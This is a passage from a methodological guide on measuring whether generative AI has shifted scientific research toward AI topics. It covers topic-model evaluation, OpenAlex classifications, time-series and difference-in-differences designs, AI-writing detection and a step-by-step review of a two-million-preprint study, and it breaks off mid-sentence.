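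Analysts can also check the topics against labels that the model never used. If they have hand-labelled AI papers, they can calculate the precision and recall of the AI topics, as they would for a dictionary. Zhou and colleagues used conferences as labels. Two papers from conferences in the same subfield, such as computer vision, had an average topic similarity of about 0.23, compared with 0.14 for papers from different subfields. The difference is in the right direction but fairly small. Zhou and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.05 between papers' main topics and the conferences where they appeared, but this means little because neither topics nor conferences have a natural order.

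### Automatic quality scores

Reading papers and running intrusion tests takes time, so many researchers choose between models with an automatic coherence score. A popular one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

NPMI = log(P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))) / −log P(both)

The probabilities come from short stretches of text, often ten words long. If "protein" and "folding" each appear in 1% of these stretches and appear together in 0.5%, their NPMI is log 50 / −log 0.005, or about 0.74. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01% and their NPMI would be 0. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words.

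*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and claimed better coherence than earlier methods. None had systematically asked people to judge the topics. It then compared LDA with two neural models on articles from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, with at least 15 people judging each topic. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. That model also did better than LDA in the intrusion test, but LDA did better when people rated the topics directly.

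Correlations with human judgements ranged from 0.17 to 0.48 across the versions of the scores they tried. They also estimated that even the best scores would show a significant difference between two sets of topics when people saw no meaningful one about a fifth of the time.

One reason is that obscure words that nearly always appear together get high scores. A topic of stock-market abbreviations had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of only 1.6 out of 3. Another, with words such as "city", "mayor" and "state", scored 0.09, though everyone found the intruder. AI research is full of abbreviations, so narrow technical topics may well get higher coherence scores than broader ones such as AI in schools.

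People's judgements have limits too. One topic combined "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", and only 23% of people found its intruder. Yet the topic made sense for a newspaper that prints property listings.

Prouteau and colleagues found similar disagreement in academic text. They fitted six kinds of model to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and had philosophy students do the intrusion test.

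| Model | Coherence score | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80 (highest) | 69% (lowest) |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62 (second lowest) | 90% (highest) |

Top2Vec is another embedding-based method. Some intruder words were easier to spot because their meaning was further from the topic's words, and this probably raised BERTopic's score. Correcting for it lowered the score by about one percentage point and did not change the ranking. The students' results for individual models are uncertain, but they suggest that an analyst who chose a model by coherence alone could have picked the one that readers understood least.

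Automatic scores can also mislead about the number of topics. In Magsarjav and colleagues' artificial collections, NPMI generally favoured too few topics when the true topics overlapped. These scores help rule out very bad models, but the choice between reasonable ones should depend on reading.

### Ready-made topics

An analyst can use a fixed classification instead of fitting a model. OpenAlex's *Topics* page describes a list of 4,516 topics, grouped into 252 subfields and 26 fields. Each paper gets up to three topics, one of which is its main topic. Because the list stays the same, different studies can use the same categories, but papers on a new theme have to go into old ones.

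The list goes back to van Eck and Waltman's *An open approach for classifying research publications*. They used citation links to group 71 million publications from 2000 to 2023 into 4,521 research areas. They then had GPT-3.5 name each area from the titles of its 250 most cited publications. They thought the names were good but didn't test them systematically.

The data come from a copy of OpenAlex released on 21 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT, so papers about ChatGPT had little time to collect citations and form areas of their own.

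*Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) lists all 77 topics in OpenAlex's AI subfield. They include "Internet Traffic Analysis and Secure E-voting", "Seismology and Earthquake Studies" and "Solar Radiation and Photovoltaics", but none is named after large language models or generative AI. The list also leaves out the topic "Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and Education", which would suit the invented study of teachers and homework.

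Tan and colleagues use this subfield to find papers outside computer science that draw on AI research. A paper qualifies if it cites at least one work whose main topic is in the subfield, and 9.3% of their 12.8 million papers do. A paper on solar panels could therefore count as drawing on AI just by citing another paper on solar panels. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the subfield may include loosely related papers and miss relevant ones. An analyst can exclude obviously unrelated topics by selecting individual topics from all 4,516 instead of using the whole subfield.

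Relying on the main topic loses information as well. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database's strengths and weaknesses, describes an article on regulating animal cruelty in China whose classification doesn't include law. A paper on chatbots in law could count as AI or as law, depending on which topic comes first. Searching all three assigned topics finds more of these papers, but the second and third topics are often poor matches.

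The topics assigned to papers can also change while the list of topics stays the same. In October 2026, OpenAlex replaced the model that assigns them. In OpenAlex's own test, two AI judges chose the best topic for each paper based on its title and abstract. The new model agreed with them 81.7% of the time and the old one 24.8%. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) cites much higher accuracy for the old model, 53% on average and 72% for papers with complete information.

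The tests measure different things, because the old model was trained to predict which citation group a paper belonged to. OpenAlex says its new test favours the new model. On arXiv papers, where the authors had chosen the category, the difference was smaller. The new model got the field right 83% of the time and the old one 75%. Still, a study from 2025 and one from 2027 could find different AI shares in the same papers. OpenAlex has kept a copy of the old assignments from 5 October 2026, so researchers can calculate the share with both the old and new assignments.

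Missing topics can create a false trend too. *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot* (Augustyn, 2026), a February post to an OpenAlex user group, reported that about 27% of records had no topic. Another user replied that the problem began in October 2025 and peaked in November, when he thought more than 80% of works had no topic. If an analyst calculated AI papers as a share of all papers, that share would have appeared to fall sharply that autumn. Counting only papers that have a topic would largely avoid this, unless AI papers were more or less likely than others to lack one.

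### When keywords and topics disagree

A keyword can quickly become much more common while the topics barely change. In *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025) analysed 56,878 student essays from a free online course on AI ethics, comparing those written before ChatGPT's release with those written at least a year after it. "Generative AI" became about 53 times as frequent, and "ChatGPT" rose from zero to about 59 uses per million words. But they saw no meaningful change in themes when they fitted ordinary and dynamic topic models to essays from the two assignments that gave students the most freedom.

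The two results are compatible. "Generative AI" rose from 0.7 to 39 uses per million words, and the later essays averaged 230 words, so the term appeared about once per hundred essays. A topic model describes the main patterns in a collection, so a term this rare would hardly affect it. Use of "bias" grew by only two thirds, but that added over 1,300 uses per million words, compared with about 38 for "generative AI".

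Leppänen and colleagues point out that the essay questions also stayed the same throughout. A student who used to discuss bias in hiring software could now discuss bias in ChatGPT, which changes some words but not the main theme. Researchers choose their own questions, so the result may not apply to research papers. Leppänen and colleagues also caution that themes may have changed in ways their models missed.

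If AI keywords become more common in papers while topic shares stay flat, authors may have relabelled existing work. The new theme may also still be small, or the model may have too few topics. To find out, the analyst can check which topics the papers with the new keyword belong to. If they are spread over many old topics, reading them will show whether the research questions have changed or only the vocabulary. If they are concentrated in one broad topic, a model with more topics may separate them.

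An AI topic may also grow while the keyword count stays flat because authors have adopted terms that aren't in the dictionary. The topic's top words are then a good source of terms to add.

### Rising topics and sudden jumps within AI research

Zhou and colleagues fitted their structural topic model to 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals, published from 1990 to 2021. They sorted the 150 topics by how their shares had changed.

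| Trend | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 45 | Classification, deep neural networks |
| Stable | 71 | Image processing, genetic algorithms |
| Declining | 34 | Multilayer perceptrons, an early kind of neural network |

Because these trends are in shares, a declining topic may still have more papers than before.

The data end a year before ChatGPT's release, so the study can't measure ChatGPT's effect. It does provide a useful baseline, since more than half of the topics were already rising or declining. A similar mix of trends after 2022 would be no reason to attribute those trends to generative AI.

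Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They extracted keywords from each paper and merged different forms of the same term, rather than fitting a topic model. They conclude that some topics stay marginal for years and then jump within one to three years, while others, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), grow smoothly.

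Khanbayov and Kurban report paper counts, but the conferences grew from 2,445 papers in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. Dividing each count by that year's total gives the share.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 8,733 | 12,121 | 19,800 |
| Language models | under 340 | 944 | 3,720 |
| Share of all papers | under 4% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Diffusion models | 128 | 757 | 2,101 |
| Share of all papers | 1.5% | 6.2% | 10.6% |

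Diffusion models are generative systems best known for making images. Both jumps remain large as shares, so growth in the conferences doesn't explain them. But the share of papers on diffusion models was already 11.8% in 2024 and fell in 2025, even though the count rose by almost a quarter. The smooth growth in reinforcement learning was mostly due to the growth of the conferences. Its count grew almost ninefold between 2017 and 2025, from 138 to 1,202, but its share only rose from 5.6% to 6.1%.

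Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether jumps can be predicted. They counted a topic as having "exploded" if its yearly number of papers at least tripled between 2022 and 2025. The conferences more than doubled in size over those years, so a topic would qualify even if its share rose by only a third, say from 3% to 4%, although they say the rule doesn't depend on the field's overall growth.

To predict which topics would jump, they looked for ones that in 2022 were new, growing fast, present at three or more of the conferences and still fairly small. Of the 71 topics with all four traits, 19 (27%) went on to explode, compared with 13.5% of all 223 topics tested. Those 19 made up most of the 30 topics that exploded, but nearly three in four of the topics with all four traits did not explode.

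The sudden rise of language models after 2022 is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, but the timing alone is not enough to show one. Two of the 2023 conferences, ICLR and CVPR, had submission deadlines before ChatGPT's release. Diffusion models also went from almost no papers to 128 by 2022, all submitted before the release, so AI topics can jump without ChatGPT.

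## Separating the effect of AI tools from earlier trends

Suppose a field's AI share rises by 0.05 percentage points every month from January 2016 to August 2025, and ChatGPT's release changes nothing. The average share after November 2022 will still be 2.9 points higher than the average up to then, because the share was already rising. For any steady rise, the gap between the two averages is the monthly rise times half the number of months in the series, here 0.05 × 58. Splitting the series at any other date, such as June 2018, would give the same gap.

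A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of generative AI with trends that were already under way. To separate them, the analyst must estimate how research would have changed without generative AI, based on the field's own past, other fields or other researchers. All three approaches rely on an assumption that the analyst can't check directly, because nobody can observe science after 2022 without generative AI.

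### How the choice of trend can decide the answer

In a hypothetical example, the AI share grows by 50% a year from 1% in 2019 to 3.4% in 2022, then stands at 9% in 2025. The table shows the 2025 predictions from three common curves fitted to the 2019–2022 data.

| Curve | Forecast for 2025 | Observed share of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.6% | 3.4 points above |
| Logistic (S-shaped, levels off below 100%) | 10.8% | 1.8 points below |
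| Exponential | 11.4% | 2.4 points below |

As in the invented collection of papers at the start, whether ChatGPT seems to have raised the share depends on the assumed trend. This is hard to notice from the four early years alone, because even the straight line comes within 0.2 percentage points of the share in each of them.

One way to choose is to fit each curve to part of the early data and see which better predicts the rest. When fitted to 2019–2021, the line predicts 2.8% for 2022, while the exponential predicts the correct 3.4%. The analyst would then prefer the exponential, though its predictions three years ahead may still be wrong.

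A longer series doesn't always give a better estimate of the earlier trend. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that AI-focused research in medicine and the social sciences began expanding in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. If a share stayed at 2% from 2010 to 2016 and then rose by half a point a year, it would reach 6.5% in 2025. But a straight line fitted to 2010–2022 would predict only 5.1%, because the flat early years make it less steep. The analyst would then attribute the 1.4-point difference to ChatGPT, even though growth did not speed up after its release.

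### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series estimates the old trend and any break from it in one regression:

share = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since release + error

"After" is 0 up to November 2022 and 1 from then on. Each coefficient has a simple meaning:

- b₀ is the share at the start of the series.
- b₁ is the monthly rise before the release.
- b₂ is any sudden jump at the release.
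- b₃ is the change in the monthly rise afterwards.

If b₁ is 0.05, b₂ is 0.4 and b₃ is 0.03, the share rises by 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 points per month after the release. Two years after the release, it is 0.4 + 24 × 0.03 = 1.12 points above the old trend. In the steady series with no break, b₂ and b₃ would both be zero.

Papers come out some time after researchers choose their questions, so an effect on research agendas should appear mainly in b₃, the change in slope. Even punctuation changed gradually. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked the share of medRxiv preprints with frequent em-dashes, which are common in AI-written prose. The share stayed at around 4% for three quarters after ChatGPT's release, then climbed to 23.5% by the third quarter of 2025. In the paper's regression, there was almost no earlier trend (0.010 per quarter) and a clear change in slope (0.199).

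It also gave a b₂ of −0.80. These coefficients are probably in log-odds, since 0.199 percentage points a quarter could not produce such a rise. If so, −0.80 would mean the odds of frequent em-dashes fell by more than half at the release, which didn't happen. A straight line is a poor fit for a curve that is flat at first and then climbs, and b₂ absorbs part of the misfit. Plotting the data next to the fitted line would reveal this kind of problem.

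The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without AI tools and that nothing else changed it at the same time. Ordinary standard errors assume that months are independent, but a month with an unusually high share tends to follow another one. Ignoring this produces too many statistically significant breaks.

Some breaks from earlier trends are also temporary, and a single b₃ for the whole period would average over them. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) used an interrupted time series on more than 600,000 preprint abstracts and found that some shifts from earlier trends in the writing later receded or reversed. The study also states that it can't show that language models caused the shifts.

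### Placebo dates

A placebo date is a false starting date, such as November 2018, when no widely used AI tool came out. If the method finds a break in the trend there too, a break in November 2022 is weak evidence that AI tools had an effect. The analyst should run this test only on data from before ChatGPT's release, because a real break in 2022 would otherwise distort the trend line fitted after the false date.

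*Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) used interrupted time series to test 175 features of headlines and found significant lasting changes after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher. These models probably didn't cause the changes, since few journalists can have used them to write headlines and Gopher apparently never had a public website. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because about 9 of 175 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold even if the method worked perfectly and no feature had changed. Others may be real changes unrelated to AI.

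An analyst can also test every possible cut-off year for a change in trend. *Return of the solo author* (2026), which studies how often scientists publish alone, compares the trend over the four years before each cut-off with the trend over the four years starting with it. For 2022, that means comparing 2018–2021 with 2022–2025. Most of 2022 came before ChatGPT, so the study also splits monthly data at ChatGPT's release and tries versions that leave out the transition period. A real break in late 2022 will also affect the results for 2020 and 2021, because their later windows include 2023. Comparing the size of the change at 2022 with the changes at much earlier years is therefore more informative than checking whether 2022 is the only year with a change.

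### Difference-in-differences

Placebo dates can't rule out another cause that began in late 2022. Difference-in-differences tries to remove such causes by subtracting the change in a comparison group:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

*Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024), which uses this method, explains that the method accounts for fixed differences between the groups, even unobserved ones. The method doesn't account for differences that change over time, so the analyst must assume that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT. This assumption is known as parallel trends.

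Whether trends are parallel depends on how the analyst measures growth. Here are invented AI shares for two fields:

| | Before | After | Change in points | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4% | 8% | 4 | 2 times |
| History | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1 | 3 times |

Education's AI share rose 3 percentage points more than history's, which suggests a positive effect, but it grew more slowly in relative terms, which suggests a negative one. Fields that start from very different AI shares can't have parallel trends on both scales unless neither share is changing. The analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results, preferably by checking which one made the trends parallel before 2022.

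That check is usually an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups separately for each year. If the gap was already widening in 2020 and 2021, the assumption is doubtful. Even if the gap did not change significantly in those years, the trends may still have differed, especially if the sample is small.

### Is any field untouched?

A comparison group should be unaffected by ChatGPT, and such a group is hard to find. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) estimated how much the share of abstracts revised with GPT grew between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023.

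| Field | Increase in GPT-revised abstracts |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 22% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 21% |
| Finance | 18% |
| Statistics | 15% |
| Economics, biology | 11% each |
| Physics | 10% |
| Mathematics | 3.5% |

Mathematics looks like the best candidate for a comparison field with little AI use, but only for 2023 and only for writing. Mathematicians may use AI to look for proofs or problems without using it to revise their abstracts. Biomedicine is no longer a candidate if the finding in the title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) is right.

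Countries that block ChatGPT don't provide an unaffected comparison group either. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used it more in countries that prohibit it. Even a scientist who has never used a chatbot can read about ChatGPT and decide to study it, so it may have affected interest in AI as a research topic in every field.

Difference-in-differences usually underestimates the effect when the comparison group is affected too. If ChatGPT raised the AI share by 3 points in education and 1 point in history, the comparison group, the estimate would be 2 points. If it raised both by 3, the estimate would be zero.

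The analyst can still ask whether groups changed by different amounts. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares authors at institutions in different language settings, using a regression with the same form as difference-in-differences. The paper notes that both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the regression estimates the difference in how they changed after 2022, not the effect of using AI.

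Differences between groups are most useful when a theory predicts them. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, expected that people who had worked together before would be slower to reorganise around AI. In 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers from 2018 to 2025, they found that authors shared fewer tasks after ChatGPT's release than the earlier trend implied, mainly in teams whose members had never collaborated before. A cause that affected all teams equally couldn't explain this difference, but something other than AI that changed how new teams form could.

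### Synthetic control

If no single field is a good comparison, a weighted average of several may be better. The synthetic control method sets the weights so that the average follows the affected field as closely as possible before 2022. In this invented example, an equally weighted average of geology and economics matches education's AI share exactly.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
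| Geology | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Economics | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Average of the two | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Education | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 6.0% |

The estimated effect in 2025 is 6.0 − 3.4 = 2.6 points. To judge whether that is unusual, the analyst repeats the procedure for every other field, treating each as if it were the affected one. OpenAlex has 26 fields, so education would have to show the largest gap to reach a p-value of 1/26, or about 4%.

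The method has two weaknesses here. First, the weights are normally positive and add up to 1, so no weighted average of other fields can match computer science, which has the highest AI share. Second, ChatGPT has also affected the fields in the pool, and a close match before 2022 doesn't correct for this. In the example, if ChatGPT added a point to the AI share in both geology and economics, the true effect on education would be 3.6 points.

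### Other causes around 2022

The pandemic distorts the years that most studies use as a baseline. Suppose COVID-19 papers make up 40% of a medical repository in 2021, and 3% of them mention AI, compared with 8% of other papers. The overall AI share is then 6%. If COVID-19 papers fall to 10% of the repository by 2023, the overall share rises to 7.5%, even though the AI share within each group has not changed. The simplest check for this composition change is to repeat the analysis without the COVID-19 papers. The pandemic also changed how scientists collaborate, and that effect is harder to remove.

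If news coverage of ChatGPT led scientists to study AI, that is an effect of ChatGPT's release but not of using the tool. An interrupted time series can only estimate the release's total effect, including publicity and any funding that followed. Isolating the effect of using the tool requires knowing who used it. Relabelling is also part of the release's total effect on how often papers mention AI, but not of its effect on what scientists study.

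Publication delay spreads even a sudden change over several years. Suppose scientists changed their research questions the day ChatGPT was released, and papers appear at an even rate between one and three years after work on them begins. None of the papers published in November 2023 would reflect the change, but half of those from November 2024 and all of those from November 2025 would. A study that treats every 2023 paper as affected would underestimate the change. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* adds that the direction of the overall bias is unknown, because changes in authors, topics and journals' decisions may coincide with the delay.

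### Detecting AI-assisted writing

To compare users with non-users, researchers need to know who used AI. Authors rarely disclose it, so most large studies infer it from word frequencies. The basic idea works even with a single word. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 11% of sentences that a language model has rewritten. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new collection, and α is the fraction of AI-written sentences, then

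3% = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 11%

and α is 20%.

The method that most of these studies use, developed by Liang and colleagues, does this with many words at once. Researchers take abstracts from before ChatGPT, have a language model rewrite them, and record how often each word appears in the two versions. For any new sentence they can then calculate two probabilities, P if a person wrote it and Q if a model did. Each is a product over the whole vocabulary, with one factor for every word that the sentence contains and one for every word it lacks. For a document with several sentences, they choose the α that maximises

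sum over sentences of log[(1 − α) × P + α × Q].

The estimate of α is more reliable for a large collection of abstracts than for a single abstract, which has only a few sentences. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, cite tests in which the error was below 3.5% and proofreading with AI raised the estimate by only about 1%. But the estimate is above zero even for papers written before AI chatbots were available. In the biomedical papers they studied, it averaged 0.05 in 2021 and 0.19 in 2025.

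If AI terms have become more common in science, a word-count detector trained on older papers could mistake a paper about AI for one written with AI. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) checked for this error in grant proposals by removing all AI-related terms and re-estimating α. Their results held. Any study that relates AI-assisted writing to AI topics needs the same check.

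### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, applied this detector to abstracts posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and the social science repository SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They counted an abstract as AI-assisted if it appeared after ChatGPT's release and its α was above 0.1. They classed authors as adopters from their first such paper. They used difference-in-differences to compare adopters' monthly output with that of authors who never had a flagged paper.

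| Repository | Increase in adopters' output relative to non-adopters |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% |
| SSRN | 59.8% |

The arXiv estimate excludes the site's main AI categories so that the boom in AI research doesn't inflate the result. Including those papers raises the estimate to 47.6%.

Scientists who publish more have more chances to be flagged as adopters, which weakens the comparison. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of abstracts, a non-user with one paper would have a 5% chance of being counted as an adopter, and a non-user with ten papers would have a 40% chance. These errors would move many people who happened to be productive after 2022 into the adopter group and leave many less productive people in the comparison group. Kusumegi and colleagues exclude the month of the first flagged paper from their overall estimates, which removes the most obvious part of the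 problem. They also acknowledge that scientists chose whether to adopt AI and that the apparent date of adoption may depend on productivity.

They tried several thresholds and found a positive effect each time, though it was smaller at high ones. With high thresholds, output also seemed to rise before adoption. They attribute this to missed earlier use of AI, which is plausible, but the same rise would appear if busy scientists were more likely to take up AI.

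Another part of the study has a better comparison because it uses a date chosen by Microsoft, which added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues used data on 246 million visits to compare people who reached arXiv papers through Bing with people who came through Google. After the change, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often, relative to Google users, and the papers they read were about two months newer. Only some Bing users would have used the chatbot, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. This is fairly good evidence that AI can change what researchers read, but it doesn't show that AI changes which research questions they take up.

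### Comparing scientists with themselves

Scientists who adopt AI tools may differ from those who don't in ambition, resources or command of English. A regression with author fixed effects compares each scientist's papers only with that scientist's other papers, which removes every difference between scientists that stays constant over time.

*AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (Yan and Ni, 2026) separates the effect of AI tools from earlier trends using about two million biomedical articles from 2021 to 2024. It measures disruption, which is high when later papers cite an article without citing its references. An author's more AI-like papers tended to be less disruptive than their other papers before 2023, but more disruptive from 2023 onward.

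Yan and Ni report that a placebo test found no shift before 2023. But for first authors, the estimated association rose from −0.395 in 2021 to −0.116 in 2022, and then to between 0.321 and 0.408 in 2023 and 2024. Much of the move toward zero therefore happened before ChatGPT could have affected many papers, and two years of earlier data are too few to establish a trend.

The meaning of the AI-writing score also changed. In 2021 high scorers were mostly people who wrote formulaically, but by 2024 they also included people who used chatbots. This change alone could reverse the score's association with disruption, even if AI had no effect on anyone's research. Author fixed effects don't correct for this, because they remove only differences between authors that stay constant over time.

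### Narrow papers, broader portfolios

Two large studies from 2026 examine whether research has become broader or narrower since ChatGPT, and their findings seem to conflict. Both compare recent research with a counterfactual trend, though neither measures the AI share.

In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) sampled 47,959 articles from 2010 to 2025, about 500 a year from each of six fields. They measured each article's breadth by how far apart its OpenAlex topics are. The distance between two topics is 1/3 if they are in the same subfield, 2/3 if they are in different subfields of the same field, and 1 if they are in different fields. Breadth is the sum, over all ordered pairs of topics, of the product of the two topics' weights and the distance between them. For an article with three equally weighted topics, two in one subfield and the third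 in another field, breadth is 2 × (1/9) × (1/3 + 1 + 1), or about 0.52.

They chose the trend much as in the example with hidden data:

1. For each field, they fitted a straight line and a quadratic curve to 2010–2018.
2. They kept whichever predicted 2019–2022 better.
3. They extended it to 2023–2025 and compared the forecast with the actual breadth.

Four fields were narrower than forecast and two were broader. The average difference was −0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.026 to 0.004. Placebo dates in 2017, 2019 and 2020 gave average differences near zero, so the method doesn't seem to produce false breaks.

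The test is careful but not very sensitive. Breadth fell by only 0.014 from 2010 to 2022, and the interval includes a fall almost twice as large after 2022. The study found no systematic break, but it did not rule one out.

Nee and colleagues also compared 83 subfields by how much AI research they had in 2010–2018. If generative AI changed breadth most where AI was already common, breadth should have changed differently in those subfields after 2022. The estimated difference was zero to five decimal places, with an interval from −0.0047 to 0.0047. Tests found no difference in breadth trends before 2023 (p = 0.75). However, only 431 of the sampled articles from 2010–2018 counted as AI, about five per subfield, so the measure of earlier AI research is noisy. Such noise tends to pull estimates toward zero. An effect of equal size in every subfield would also give a difference of zero.

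Zheng and colleagues followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and compared their publications with a straight line fitted to 2011–2022.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Above the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields per scientist | 2.3 | 2.8 | 15.6% |
| Scientists publishing in a field new to them | 30.4% | 35.5% | 23.2% |

The second figure implies a forecast of about 28.8% for 2025, so about 1.6 of the 6.7 points above trend come from assuming that an earlier decline would have continued.

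Part of the rise may also come from how Zheng and colleagues chose their sample. They kept only scientists with at least three papers from 2023 to 2025 and at least three from before 2022. This guarantees some output in the recent years but not in any particular earlier year, and people who publish more papers in a year have more chances to appear in several fields. The rise remained when they controlled for the number of papers and compared each scientist with their own record in other years, so the sampling probably doesn't explain all of it.

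Zheng and colleagues then compared scientists whose papers from 2023 to 2025 had an average α above 0.15 with those below 0.05, after matching them on career stage, field, country group and recent output. The heavy users of AI writing already published in more fields before 2023, and the gap widened afterward. The researchers conclude that adventurous scientists were more likely to take up AI and that AI may have reinforced their habits, but they don't claim that it caused the change. Their results by career stage also fit poorly with a simple effect of AI writing, because younger scientists use it more but established scientists moved furthest from their earlier references.

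The two studies can both be right because one measures the breadth of individual papers and the other measures the breadth of a researcher's whole portfolio. For example, a cancer researcher might publish four papers on tumours in 2022, then three on tumours and one on medical sensors in 2025. Each paper would be as narrow as before, but the researcher would now work in two fields.

Nee and colleagues also have some data on individual scientists, where the disagreement is smaller. For articles from 2023 to 2025, authors' publications over the previous five years were slightly broader than in 2010–2014, by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used each author's last ten papers instead, the increase was about half as large and no longer clearly different from zero. Most of the five-year period came before ChatGPT. For an article from 2024, the measure covers 2019 to 2023, so it could hardly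 show a change like the one Zheng and colleagues found in 2025.

### From using AI to studying it

No published study appears to have shown that scientists who start using AI tools later move into AI topics. The closest is by Qian and colleagues, who obtained about 5,700 confidential grant proposals to the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health from two large American universities, along with public data on some 131,000 grants.

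When the same investigator's proposals showed more AI-assisted writing, they were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Among funded grants, going from low to high AI use corresponded to a drop of 4 or 5 percentile points in distinctiveness. AI's smoother wording doesn't seem to explain this, because having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 hardly changed their distinctiveness. The proposals with more AI-assisted writing were no further from the investigators' own earlier proposals, so there is no sign so far that these scientists left their established lines of research. Qian and colleagues didn't test specifically for a move toward AI topics, and they caution that investigators may use AI more for safer projects.

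Zheng and colleagues found that more scientists combined biomedical research with papers in OpenAlex's AI subfield after 2022. That result covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show whether the scientists who moved into AI research were the ones using AI to write.

Working on AI topics could also lead researchers to use AI tools, rather than the reverse. Yan and Ni note that AI-assisted writing increased more among authors with earlier experience of AI research. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) examines the same relationship by identifying authors who had published in the AI subfield before 2023. AI specialists were also overrepresented in Anthropic's data on Claude, so their greater use of AI tools may be enough to explain why tool use and AI topics are correlated.

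A third factor could explain both the use of AI tools and the move toward AI topics. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that AI-modified text is more common among authors who often post preprints and in papers that closely resemble others, which may be a sign of a crowded field. AI research is crowded and produces many preprints. A scientist who moved into it for the funding might then start using chatbots to keep up, in which case the move would have caused the chatbot use.

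*Adapting to LLMs* (2025) compares scientists' papers from before and after they took up research on language models. It finds that the share of interdisciplinary work rose from 15% to 32% among outsiders to the field, and from 19% to 29% among insiders. But it identifies these scientists by their research topic, so it can't show whether using a chatbot led any of them to that topic.

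## A published study checked step by step: two million preprints

In October 2025, Qi and colleagues posted one of the most direct studies of whether generative AI has turned research toward AI topics. They used most of the methods described so far, including keyword counts, a topic model and an interrupted time series. Their paper gives enough figures for a reader to check many of the results without the underlying data.

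### How the study worked

Qi and colleagues collected titles, abstracts, authors, subjects and dates from four preprint repositories, from January 2016 to August 2025.

| Repository | Preprints | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,741,715 | 82.4% |
| bioRxiv | 294,073 | 13.9% |
| medRxiv (from 2019) | 58,292 | 2.8% |
| SocArXiv (from 2018) | 18,565 | 0.9% |
| All four | 2,112,645 | 100% |

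The researchers asked whether generative AI had sped up publishing, changed collaboration and writing style, shifted research toward AI topics, and affected some disciplines more than others. To measure work on AI topics, they flagged every preprint whose title or abstract matched a keyword pattern. They also used matrix factorisation to find 120 topics in the same text, then read each topic's most frequent terms to look for AI topics.

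The study compared the average AI share before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 using t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. It also fitted a straight line to the share after the release and recorded the first month in which each subject's AI share passed 1%.

### What it found

On arXiv, the AI share rose from under 5% before ChatGPT to nearly 20% by mid-2025. It rose more gradually on medRxiv and SocArXiv, to between 5% and 10%, and levelled off at around 2% on bioRxiv. The differences between subjects were much larger.

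| Subject | AI share after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Computational linguistics, computer vision | 40–80% by 2025 |
| Physics, mathematics | Below 20% |
| Genomics, neuroscience | About 10% |
| Most medRxiv subjects | Below 10–15% |
| Microbiology, particle physics | Below 10% |

The share hardly changed in most subjects, including ecology and evolutionary biology, but rose a lot in a few. On medRxiv, the growth was mainly in health informatics and diagnostics.

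The figures for computing look plausible. Shape of Code, a software engineering blog, reported in March 2026 that about 70% of new software engineering papers on arXiv were related to large language models.

### Do the percentages add up?

The paper's summary of its findings says that the AI share rose from under 2% in 2022 to about 9% in 2025. It doesn't explain how to get a single figure from four repositories, but a simple average comes close. Taking 7.5% as the midpoint for medRxiv and SocArXiv,

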